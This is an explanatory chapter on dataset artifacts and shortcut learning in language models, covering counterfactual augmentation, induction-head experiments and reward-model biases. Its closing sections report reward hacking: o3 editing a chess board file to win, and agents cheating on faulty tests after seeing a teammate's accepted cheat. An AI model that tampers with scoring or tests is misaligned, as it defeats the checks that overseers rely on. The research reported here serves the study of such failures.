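Repairing the data also lets researchers test whether the artifact causes a model to follow the shortcut. They train two models with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the repaired data, and test both on the same conflict set. If only the model trained on the original data follows the shortcut, the artifact is the cause. Testing a single model can't establish this, because the model may have learned the shortcut earlier, from other data.

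Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, using six open-weight language models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the artifact was an opinion at the end of the prompt, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the artifact was the person's gender. In the skewed training data, one value of the artifact appeared in 95% of the items with one label and 5% of the items with the other. The test data reversed these shares.

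The table gives the average AUROC, on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Fine-tuning data | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Skewed | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Balanced | 0.688 | 0.938 |

For occupation, the models did fairly well before fine-tuning and badly after training on skewed data, so the skewed data produced most of the shortcut. For maths, the models already followed the stated opinion before fine-tuning. The skewed data made this only slightly worse, so an auditor who tested only the fine-tuned models would have blamed the wrong dataset. Balanced data greatly reduced the problem in both cases.

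Matton and colleagues also offer a fallback for people who cannot retrain a model. They make a copy of each input with each value of the artifact, run the model on all the copies and average the outputs. Their best automatic version scored 0.725 on maths and 0.930 on occupation, close to or above the scores from training on balanced data. With a different fine-tuning method, it fell well short of balanced training on maths (0.676 against 0.791). The method works only for a known artifact, and each answer takes several runs.

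The comparison needs a control, because a repair often changes more than the artifact. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among listed options. Reordering the options changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples with the options shuffled reduced this to 7.2%, but fine-tuning on the same examples without shuffling also reduced it, to 11.4%. Shuffling therefore accounts for 4.2 points of the 18.6-point improvement, and the additional training accounts for the rest.

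Changing the model worked better than either. Khan and L fine-tuned a version that gives all the options the same positions and stops them from attending to one another, and reordering the options changed only 0.5% of its answers. Accuracy was about 86% in all three fine-tuned models. A language model wrote the questions and labels, so these figures may not hold for questions written by people.

A gain in accuracy after changing the data doesn't prove that the model was using a shortcut. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) added copies of logic problems with shuffled premises to the training data of Llama-3-8B. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 81.7% on problems in the original order and from 68.7% to 80.2% on shuffled ones. If the model had relied on premise order, it should have gained much more on the shuffled problems. The gap between the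 two orders was only two points to begin with, so the extra examples probably helped in some other way. The gain remained between models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain it.

### Copying by content or by position

All the repairs so far make the shortcut wrong on some of the training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn the intended computation even when the shortcut is right on every training item, if the data are varied enough to make the shortcut hard to learn.

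Their task is to copy the token that followed a special *trigger* token. With # as the trigger, a sequence might be

k m p # x r a b #

The trigger has just appeared for the second time, so the model should output x, the token that came after it the first time. There are three irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and three between x and the second trigger. In the training data, these two gaps always have the same length ℓ, although ℓ can differ between sequences.

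Two rules solve every such sequence. The content rule finds the earlier trigger and copies the next token, as an induction head does. The position rule uses only the sequence length. The second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. In the example, T is 9, so the answer is at position 5.

A conflict item has unequal gaps. In "k # x m p r a b #", the content rule still gives x, but the position rule gives p, the token at position 5.

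Kawata and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer. The input at each position states the position, the token there and the token before it, which lets a single layer carry out the content rule. All the weights start at zero, and the analysis follows one large gradient step on each of the two weight matrices. After those steps, the attention weights contain a mixture of both rules:

- from position T, attend to the middle of the sequence;
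- from a trigger, attend to any token that comes just after the same trigger.

If every training sequence has the same gap, these two associations are equally strong. If the gaps vary, the position rule needs a separate association for each length, such as position 9 to position 5 or position 11 to position 6, and each one grows only when a sequence of that length appears. The content association is the same at every length, so every sequence strengthens it.

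The *max-sum ratio* compares the strongest positional association with the total that goes to the content rule:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. The division by ℓ reflects the start of training, when the model spreads its attention evenly over the T tokens. Each token in a long sequence then receives less attention and a weaker training signal, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ.

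With a single gap of 3, the largest term is the only term, so R = 1. With gaps of 3 to 8 in equal shares, the shares cancel out:

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27

The number of different triggers also matters. With N triggers, the content rule needs an association for each, and each association receives only 1/N of the signal, while the positional associations are unaffected. The model should therefore follow the content rule when R is below a value on the order of 1/N. The theorem gives two thresholds, both proportional to 1/N. The trained model copies correctly whatever the two gaps are when R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences when R is above the upper one. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so it can't be used to determine exactly where a particular dataset falls.

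The attention weights of two models, both trained with two triggers, fit this account. The model trained only on a gap of 3 had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a much weaker content association. In the model trained on gaps of 3 to 8, the positional links were spread out and faint, and the content association was the strongest.

In a larger set of experiments, Kawata and colleagues varied the shortest and longest gaps within the range 3 to 15. They trained each model on 8,192 sequences and tested it on 1,024 with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased, and with more triggers, models needed a wider range of gaps to reach the same accuracy. They also measured the shortcut rate for the position rule, which is how often the model output the token at position (T + 1)/2. This rate fell as the range of gaps grew. Some models made a second positional error,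 choosing the position where the answer would be in the shortest training sequences.

### Why longer gaps help more than a wider range

With six gaps in equal shares, R is at least 1/6, and it equals 1/6 only if all six terms are equal. The terms for short gaps are far from equal because 1/ℓ falls steeply at first. R is 0.41 for gaps of 1 to 6, 0.27 for gaps of 3 to 8, and 0.20 for gaps of 10 to 15, even though all three ranges are equally wide.

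When the smallest gap is 1, widening the range reduces R very slowly. Reducing R to 0.1 would take every gap from 1 to 12,367, because the sum of 1/ℓ grows only logarithmically. When the smallest gap is 10, the gaps from 10 to 26 are enough.

The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues worked out which mix of gaps needs the least compute while keeping R at or below 1/N. The mix uses gaps 1 to N, each with a share proportional to its length. For four triggers, the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences. Every q_ℓ/ℓ is then 0.1 and R is 0.25, whereas equal shares would give an R of 0.48.

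The researchers also trained a more ordinary transformer, with three layers, small networks between the attention steps and a standard optimiser (AdamW). It had to find the previous token by itself. As the training data became more varied, accuracy on unequal gaps again rose and positional errors fell, but more gradually than in the one-layer model. These runs used only one trigger, so they don't test the 1/N threshold. They also stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so longer training might have changed the rule the model learned.

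Someone who wrote this training set would do better to make some of the gaps unequal, so that the position rule gives wrong answers. The result is more useful when such exceptions are unavailable, because more varied data might still help even if every new item fits the artifact. It is uncertain how far this extends, because the proof covers only single-layer models that encode each position separately. Many current models encode relative distances instead, which Kawata and colleagues leave for future work.

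### The case for counterfactual examples

A program can shuffle options or vary gaps, but it can't easily rewrite a film review, so *counterfactual augmentation* uses a person or a language model to edit the examples. The editor changes either the answer or the artifact and keeps the other fixed, so that the artifact appears with different answers.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive IMDB reviews into negative ones, and negative into positive, without making unnecessary edits. In the original reviews, words such as "horror" and "romantic" predicted the label. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the original and edited reviews combined, each appeared about equally often with both labels. The editing for this task and a second one, on natural language inference,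 cost $10,778.

The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, an older and smaller type of network.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

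The middle row controls for the amount of data. Doubling the number of ordinary reviews barely improved the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on edited reviews, while adding the same number of edited reviews raised it by 36 points. BERT had much less to gain, probably because its pretraining had already exposed it to text in which these patterns did not hold.

A model trained on edited reviews has an advantage when the test reviews are edited too, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on a mixture of original and edited reviews beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

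For NLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI items, and the researchers then repeated the hypothesis-only test. A classifier trained on 8,300 original items was right 60% of the time, and one trained on 8,300 items, some original and some revised, was right 44% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%, so the revisions weakened the artifact considerably but did not remove it. A classifier trained on 500,000 original hypotheses scored 69%, but comparing that with 44% would exaggerate the effect of the revisions because the training sets differ so much in size.

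*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) changes the artifact instead. The paper uses hospital notes, where a doctor's or nurse's writing style can predict the diagnosis because certain patients go to certain staff. The ideal training set would contain every note as each staff member would have written it.

A language model asked to imitate a writer may add false details. For example, if a doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the imitation may include blood pressure readings that the patient never had. Feder and colleagues instead paired patients who had similar medicines and test results but whose final notes had different authors. They used a language model's activations to represent the notes, measured the change from the matched patient's earlier note to the final one, and added that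 change to the first patient's earlier note. On notes from a different source, the resulting classifier's precision was more than 7 points higher than the baseline's, and its recall was more than 8 points higher.

They also compared methods on restaurant reviews, after selecting reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. On reviews where that correlation no longer held, accuracy was:

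- 64% with no repair;
- 62% after a language model wrote additional reviews with no further guidance;
- 68% with reweighting;
- 75% with counterfactual reviews based on matched examples.

The repair lowered the score by about one point on data without the planted correlation. The reweighting gave each example a weight of w = P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), where y is the label and c the artifact. If half the reviews are positive, half mention food, and 45% are positive and mention food, a positive review that mentions food gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and a positive review that doesn't gets 0.25/0.05 = 5.

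Feder and colleagues argue that training with accurate counterfactuals takes less data than reweighting, especially when the artifact and the label are strongly correlated, because reweighting then depends on the few examples that break the correlation. In their simulations, inaccurate counterfactuals did the most harm when the correlation was strong, but reweighting worked better only when the counterfactuals were very inaccurate.

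### The case against

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found a serious weakness in editing examples to change the answer. Suppose the premise says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker can turn "the two children are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If workers mostly change the verb, the number words stay the same in both members of each pair, so they appear equally with both labels. The method will then teach the model to ignore numbers, just as it teaches a model to ignore "horror", even though a number can determine the answer.

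In a linear model, features that the edits never touch provably become indistinguishable from artifacts, even if they are legitimate evidence. Under simplifying assumptions, augmentation does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

To test the idea on real data, Joshi and He sorted the NLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original items and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items. The columns below show accuracy on different types of edit:

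| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI items | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| With inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit helped models on examples with that kind of edit and hurt them on examples with other kinds. Using more kinds of edit, with the number of items held at 1,400, improved accuracy on MultiNLI more than adding items did. Counterfactual data was better than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 items, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of edit while ordinary data kept adding variety. With the full set of edits, BERT did about as well on MultiNLI as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), and RoBERTa did worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

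The edits also strengthened an artifact they were supposed to weaken. Hypotheses with "no" or "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI data. On test items where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. The edits also made high word overlap a stronger sign of entailment, but both models already scored below 10% on the HANS items where high overlap does not mean entailment, so accuracy could not fall much further.

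The extra negation must come mainly from the revised hypotheses. When a worker changes only the premise, the same hypothesis appears again with a different label, which weakens any link between its words and the label. When a worker rewrites the hypothesis, adding "not" is still the easiest way to contradict the premise. This suggests editing the part of the input that does not contain the artifact.

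The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kaushik and colleagues got their best results on sentiment, where reviewers express an opinion in many places and workers had to change many of them. In their own NLI results, BERT was less accurate on ordinary SNLI items when trained on the mixture of original and edited items (73.5%) than when trained on the same number of original items (77.8%). Counterfactual examples seem most worthwhile when data are scarce and the edits are varied.

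### Recent repairs that use language models

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first finds word pairs that predict the label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which appears only in contradictions. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise so that the label changes, and a panel of models discards any item on which its members disagree. The training set contained 14,631 original items with such phrases, their 14,631 counterfactuals, and an equal number of ordinary items, with a new sample drawn for each pass through the data so that the model would not forget the ordinary task.

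The share of pairs on which a small model, ELECTRA-Small, labeled both items correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same process produced the 468 test pairs, so the gain partly reflects practice on one style of edit. The repair also appears incomplete, because it turns contradictions into entailments but never into neutral items, so "nobody is" still indicates that the answer is not neutral. A phrase that carried no information about the answer would appear with each of the three labels a third of the time.

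Narrow coverage is a problem for images too. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the regions that an image model relied on most, blurred or filled them, and trained the model on the edited images with their original labels. This pushes the model to use the rest of the picture, such as a swan's wings as well as its head. With a CLIP model, they report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on a set of drawings and other renditions. Choosing edits this way could make text augmentation less repetitive, but they tested it only on images.

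Developers of language models often don't know what the artifact is. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models whose political lean changed on unrelated topics after they were fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The proposed method, GRASP, identifies the unintended factor from the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model, then repeats the training while blocking updates that would make the model rely more on that factor. It doesn't erase the factor, because the original model may need it for legitimate purposes, as it would its knowledge of politics.

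*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) changes the prompts but not the answers. During fine-tuning, the prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the request, which is absent when people use the model. The paper reports that the method reduces reliance on spurious correlations while limiting the damage to what the model learns from the same data. It is attractive when nobody can correct the answers, although someone still has to describe the behaviour well enough to ask for it.

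Switching to another training algorithm is a less dependable fix. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences, DPO and KTO. The tasks included maths and answering questions about documents, with spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and no method was best throughout.

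### Checking that a repair worked

An auditor should test a repaired model on a new conflict set, built by a different method from the one used for the repair. In Joshi and He's results, training on insertions scored 4 points higher than training on ordinary data when the test used inserted words, but 14 points lower when the test used changed negation. If a language model wrote the training edits, the test items could come from templates, as in HANS, or from people who have not read the edits. The auditor should also run the old model on the new set, along with a control model trained with the same amount of additional but unaltered data.

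The next step is to search the repaired dataset for shortcuts as if it were new, with the same partial-input baselines and word counts as before. A repair can leave a neighbouring shortcut in place, as shuffling the premises did in the arithmetic experiments of Lin and colleagues. It can also add one through the editing itself. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from original ones, and it succeeded 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. (For NLI, models could barely do better than always giving the more common answer.)

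A model may still be able to use an old shortcut if it can recognise the editing style. Suppose "horror" predicts a negative label in the original reviews. The edits reverse the labels, so the word predicts a positive label in the edited reviews. A model that recognises edited text could treat "horror" as negative in original reviews and positive in edited ones. Counting words in the combined data would miss this, because "horror" appears equally often with both labels, and so does the editing style. An auditor can check for the shortcut by counting words separately in the original and edited reviews, and by testing the model on original reviews whose labels break the old pattern.

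The last check is whether the model can still do the task. Its score on the old test set is a poor measure of this, because the shortcut inflated the score before the repair. If the two-number model learns to compare numbers and is right 88% of the time regardless of their order, its score on the old test set falls from 90% to 88%, but its accuracy on the exceptions rises from 0% to 88%. After training on Kaushik and colleagues' mixture, BERT lost four points on ordinary SNLI items, but its accuracy on items with revised premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%. At least part of the four-point loss may therefore have occurred because artifacts no longer helped the model.

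If accuracy on the old test set falls after the data is changed, splitting the set helps to show why. If accuracy falls only on items where the artifact pointed to the right answer, the model probably just can no longer use the shortcut. If it also falls on items that never contained the artifact, the change has damaged the intended ability. Abilities outside the task need testing too, since the prompt-injection defences that Li and Zhao tested often damaged agents' basic use of tools.

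## Artifacts in reward data and their link to reward hacking

The datasets discussed so far have a correct answer for every input. Much of a chat model's later training can't rely on such answers, because there is no single correct way to explain a tax rule or turn down a request. Developers instead collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people or another AI model choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the *policy* at this stage, to write responses that score highly.

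An artifact in the preference data can affect both the reward model and the policy trained with it. If long responses usually win, the reward model may learn to give longer responses higher scores, and the policy may then learn to write long responses. This is one cause of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

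The reward model R takes a prompt x and a response, and returns a number. Its *margin* on a pair is the score of the chosen response y⁺ minus the score of the rejected response y⁻:

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

The standard training method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) as the probability that a person prefers the chosen response, and minimises the average of

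L = −log σ(m)

Increasing the margin from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88% and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127, regardless of why the chosen response was better.

Length alone can lower this loss, as position did in the two-number task. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, giving the longer response a fixed reward bonus of ln 4 (about 1.39) reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500.

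Formatting, a confident tone, stock phrases and agreement with the user (*sycophancy*) can work in the same way. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and to some extent with tone and sycophancy. The direction of the length bias depends on the data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that several reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions in mathematics.

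A long response can be better because it includes a step that a short one leaves out. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the reward model would still favour the response if its surface features changed but its content stayed the same.

### How a small bias becomes a large change in behaviour

The usual objective for training the policy π is to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model before this stage of training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

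π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β)

Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, one long and one short, and the original model writes each half the time. The reward model scores the long one 0.3 higher, which is a predicted preference of only σ(0.3), or 57%. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the long response by e³, or about 20, so the optimal policy writes it 95% of the time. The formula amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, which is why the method works. Training rarely reaches this optimum but pushes the policy towards it.

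A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If 5% of a model's responses contain a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 responses contains it. The phrase can then determine which response the user sees, even if it is too rare to matter in ordinary output.

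Yang and colleagues used maths problems with checkable final answers to measure the effect of optimisation. They trained several reward models on pairs of solutions, then trained a policy against each one. The reward models included their own, CausalRM, and two earlier attempts to improve robustness, GoalRM and InfoRM.

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy, two familiar problem sets | Policy's accuracy, five other sets |
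|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the standard reward model, yet the policy trained against it lost 19 points on the familiar problems and 30 on the others. As training continued, predicted reward and true accuracy diverged sharply. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation, because the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the pairs. The divergence between reward and accuracy shows that reward hacking occurred, but it does not identify the feature the policy exploited.

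### Rewriting only the surface

The counterfactual test for a reward model takes five steps:

1. Score both responses in a pair and record the margin.
2. Rewrite the chosen response so that one surface feature changes, for example by removing the headings or the confident phrases.
3. Check that the content is the same.
4. Score the rewrite against the original rejected response.
5. Record how far the margin moved and whether it fell below zero. A negative margin means that the preference has flipped.

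Averaging the changes for each kind of rewrite then shows which features matter most. The auditor should keep the sign of each change, since a bias against long responses needs a different repair from a bias towards them. It also makes sense to run the test in reverse, adding headings and confident phrases to the rejected response, because a policy could learn to do the same with a bad answer.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into reward model training. It makes the rewrites in advance with fixed rules. For chat responses, the rules strip formatting, cut repetition and replace flattering or formulaic wording, and they shorten a response only if it is much longer than the rejected one. Rewrites of maths must keep every number, and rewrites of code must leave the code itself unchanged. The method discards rewrites whose token overlap with the original falls below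 55% for chat, 75% for code or 85% for maths. Token overlap is a weak check on meaning, since deleting "not" can reverse a sentence while leaving nearly all its tokens in place.

During training, DynaCF compares the current margin m with the margin m_k of each of the K rewrites:

Δ_k = |m − m_k|

F_k = 1 if m_k < 0, and 0 otherwise

s = (1/K) ΣΔ_k + μ · (1/K) ΣF_k

w = max(w_min, 1 − γs)

The sensitivity s is the average change in the margin plus a penalty μ times the share of rewrites that flip the preference. The weight w then multiplies the pair's standard Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 and w_min to 0.1, so even the most sensitive pairs keep a tenth of their full weight. A pair with no valid rewrite keeps its full weight.

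In an invented example, a pair has a margin of 0.8. Removing the headings lowers the margin to 0.6, while cutting the repetition instead lowers it to −0.1, which flips the preference. The changes of 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.55. If μ is 0.2, the flip penalty is 0.2 × ½ = 0.1, because one of the two edits causes a flip. The sensitivity is 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65, and the weight is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The pair's loss falls from 0.371 to 0.130, so it has about a third of its usual effect on the reward model.

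The formula measures changes in absolute units, which is a weakness. If a margin falls from 5 to 4, the sensitivity is 1 and the weight drops to the minimum, although the reward model still assigns its choice a probability of 98%. An audit can avoid this problem by reporting the flip rate separately.

### What DynaCF achieved

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse responses written in plain or elaborate styles. The better response is more elaborate in Easy pairs, matches the worse one in style in Normal pairs, and is plainer in Hard pairs. The Hard pairs are therefore a conflict set for the rule "choose the more elaborate response".

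| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

On the Hard pairs, the standard 4B model scored the worse response higher 58.7% of the time. DynaCF reduced this to 50.0% with almost no loss on the Easy pairs, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it added only 12% overhead to training. But the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank only from 50 points to 41 in the 4B model and from 40.5 to 36 in the 8B model, so most of the reliance on style remained. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller, and on RewardBench2 the 8B model improved only from 67.9% to 68.0%.

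The repair improved the 4B model's accuracy on Hard pairs only when Liu and colleagues updated the sensitivities repeatedly during training. Accuracy was 41.3% with standard training, without the repair. It fell to 38.5% when they calculated the sensitivities once before training, and to 40.2% when they calculated them once after a short warm-up. With repeated updates, accuracy rose steadily as the updates became more frequent, from 44.1% with the least frequent updates to 50.0% with the full method.

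Their explanation is that an untrained reward model does not yet rely on the cues it will later learn, so using its sensitivities to weight the pairs lowers the weight of the wrong ones.

DynaCF also differs from ordinary counterfactual augmentation because it never trains on the rewrites. When Liu and colleagues added them as extra preference pairs, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the extra pairs were given more weight. Some rewrites may have lost useful content, in which case training on them would teach the reward model to ignore such omissions.

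### Adding pairs that separate quality from surface

Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds new pairs to the reward model's training data. A language model first identifies which qualities matter for a response, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the better version becomes the chosen response. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to quality.

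Other pairs teach the reward model to ignore surface features such as length and formatting. These pairs can be made by paraphrasing a response and labeling the two versions a tie, but a paraphrase can change the content by accident. Srivastava and colleagues got their best RewardBench results by taking two existing responses and pairing them with an unrelated question. Neither response answers the new question, so both are equally useless regardless of length or formatting. This method doesn't require listing the surface features or editing them.

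For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The full objective adds this to the ordinary loss on the pairs that differ in quality.

Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a reward model that was built on Gemma-2-9B and compares two responses directly. The standard model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier augmentation method, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. With Bradley-Terry training, Crome led RRM by only two points (85.5% against 83.5%), and RRM did better on the difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%).

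Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat both alternatives on 21 of them. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower in relative terms than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Much of Crome's advantage therefore comes from its higher accuracy on RewardBench.

On a similar reading, the best-of-N results show that Crome has a real advantage over the standard reward model, but not one that grows with the number of candidates (N). GPT-4 compared the responses that the two models selected. As N rose from 4 to 32, Crome's win rate rose from 28% to 45% and the standard model's from 14% to 22%, because ties became rarer. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons with a winner at every N, so its rising win rate doesn't show that it resists optimisation better. GPT-4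 may also have stylistic biases of its own.

### Penalising the cue, or separating it out

Ye and colleagues designed PRISM for measurable cues. It counts characters, calculates vocabulary variety and asks GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. During training, it adds a penalty equal to the squared correlation between the reward and each measure. It also places slightly more emphasis on pairs whose responses have similar measurements, because the cues cannot explain why one response was preferred.

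With Llama-3 8B, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for standard training. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but it was right on only 46.9% of the Hard pairs, against 90.6% of the Easy ones, so style still had a large influence. This may be because formatting was apparently not among the measured features. Checking for near-zero correlations therefore can't replace testing on a conflict set.

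The list of measured features also includes helpfulness, which seems an odd thing to discourage a reward model from tracking.

CausalRM, which doesn't need a list of cues, splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. Training fits a second predictor to recover the preference from the other part and adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail.

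In one test, Yang and colleagues planted an artifact in a dialogue dataset. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each response independently, only the chosen response had it in 64% of pairs and only the rejected one had it in 4%, so favouring the phrase was right 16 times as often as it was wrong. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of response had the phrase, so it was no longer correlated with quality.

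The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. In 42% of the test pairs, exactly one response would have the phrase. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs and kept its usual accuracy on the others would score about 62%, so the standard model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

It is less clear why CausalRM resisted the planted phrase. The phrase predicted the preferred response in training, and nothing in the objective obviously keeps a predictive cue out of the part that determines the reward. CausalRM limits how much information that part can hold, which may favour features that help with more of the pairs. Without an explanation, a test with one planted phrase is weak evidence that CausalRM would resist subtler cues.

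### Is reward hacking a kind of shortcut learning?

Ye and colleagues describe reward hacking as one manifestation of shortcut learning. On this view, it differs from other shortcut learning only in the training signal. A long response predicts the label "preferred" just as the word "nobody" predicts the label "contradiction", and better data should help. This view is correct for the reward models described above.

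The objection concerns the policy, especially one that works as an agent and can run commands, edit files and try again. Such a model can look for an exploit during the task without having learned one from its training data. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and won no games fairly. An auditor listing the artifacts in o3's training data probably would not have included editing the board file.

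That example is not decisive, because training could produce a general habit of tampering with whatever determines the score. Tasks that rewarded tampering would reinforce the habit even if none of them involved chess. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that is how it usually happens, the agent learns the tendency to tamper in training but finds the particular exploit itself.

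The two accounts make different predictions. If agents only repeat learned exploits, removing those exploits from training should stop the cheating, and agents should cheat mainly when a familiar cue is present. If agents search for exploits, their cheating should depend on what they know about the scoring, and they should cheat in ways that nobody showed them.

### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

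*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights never changed. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Their instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which counted as cheating.

When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Tests of single agents would therefore have badly underestimated how often agents cheat in a team after seeing an accepted cheat.

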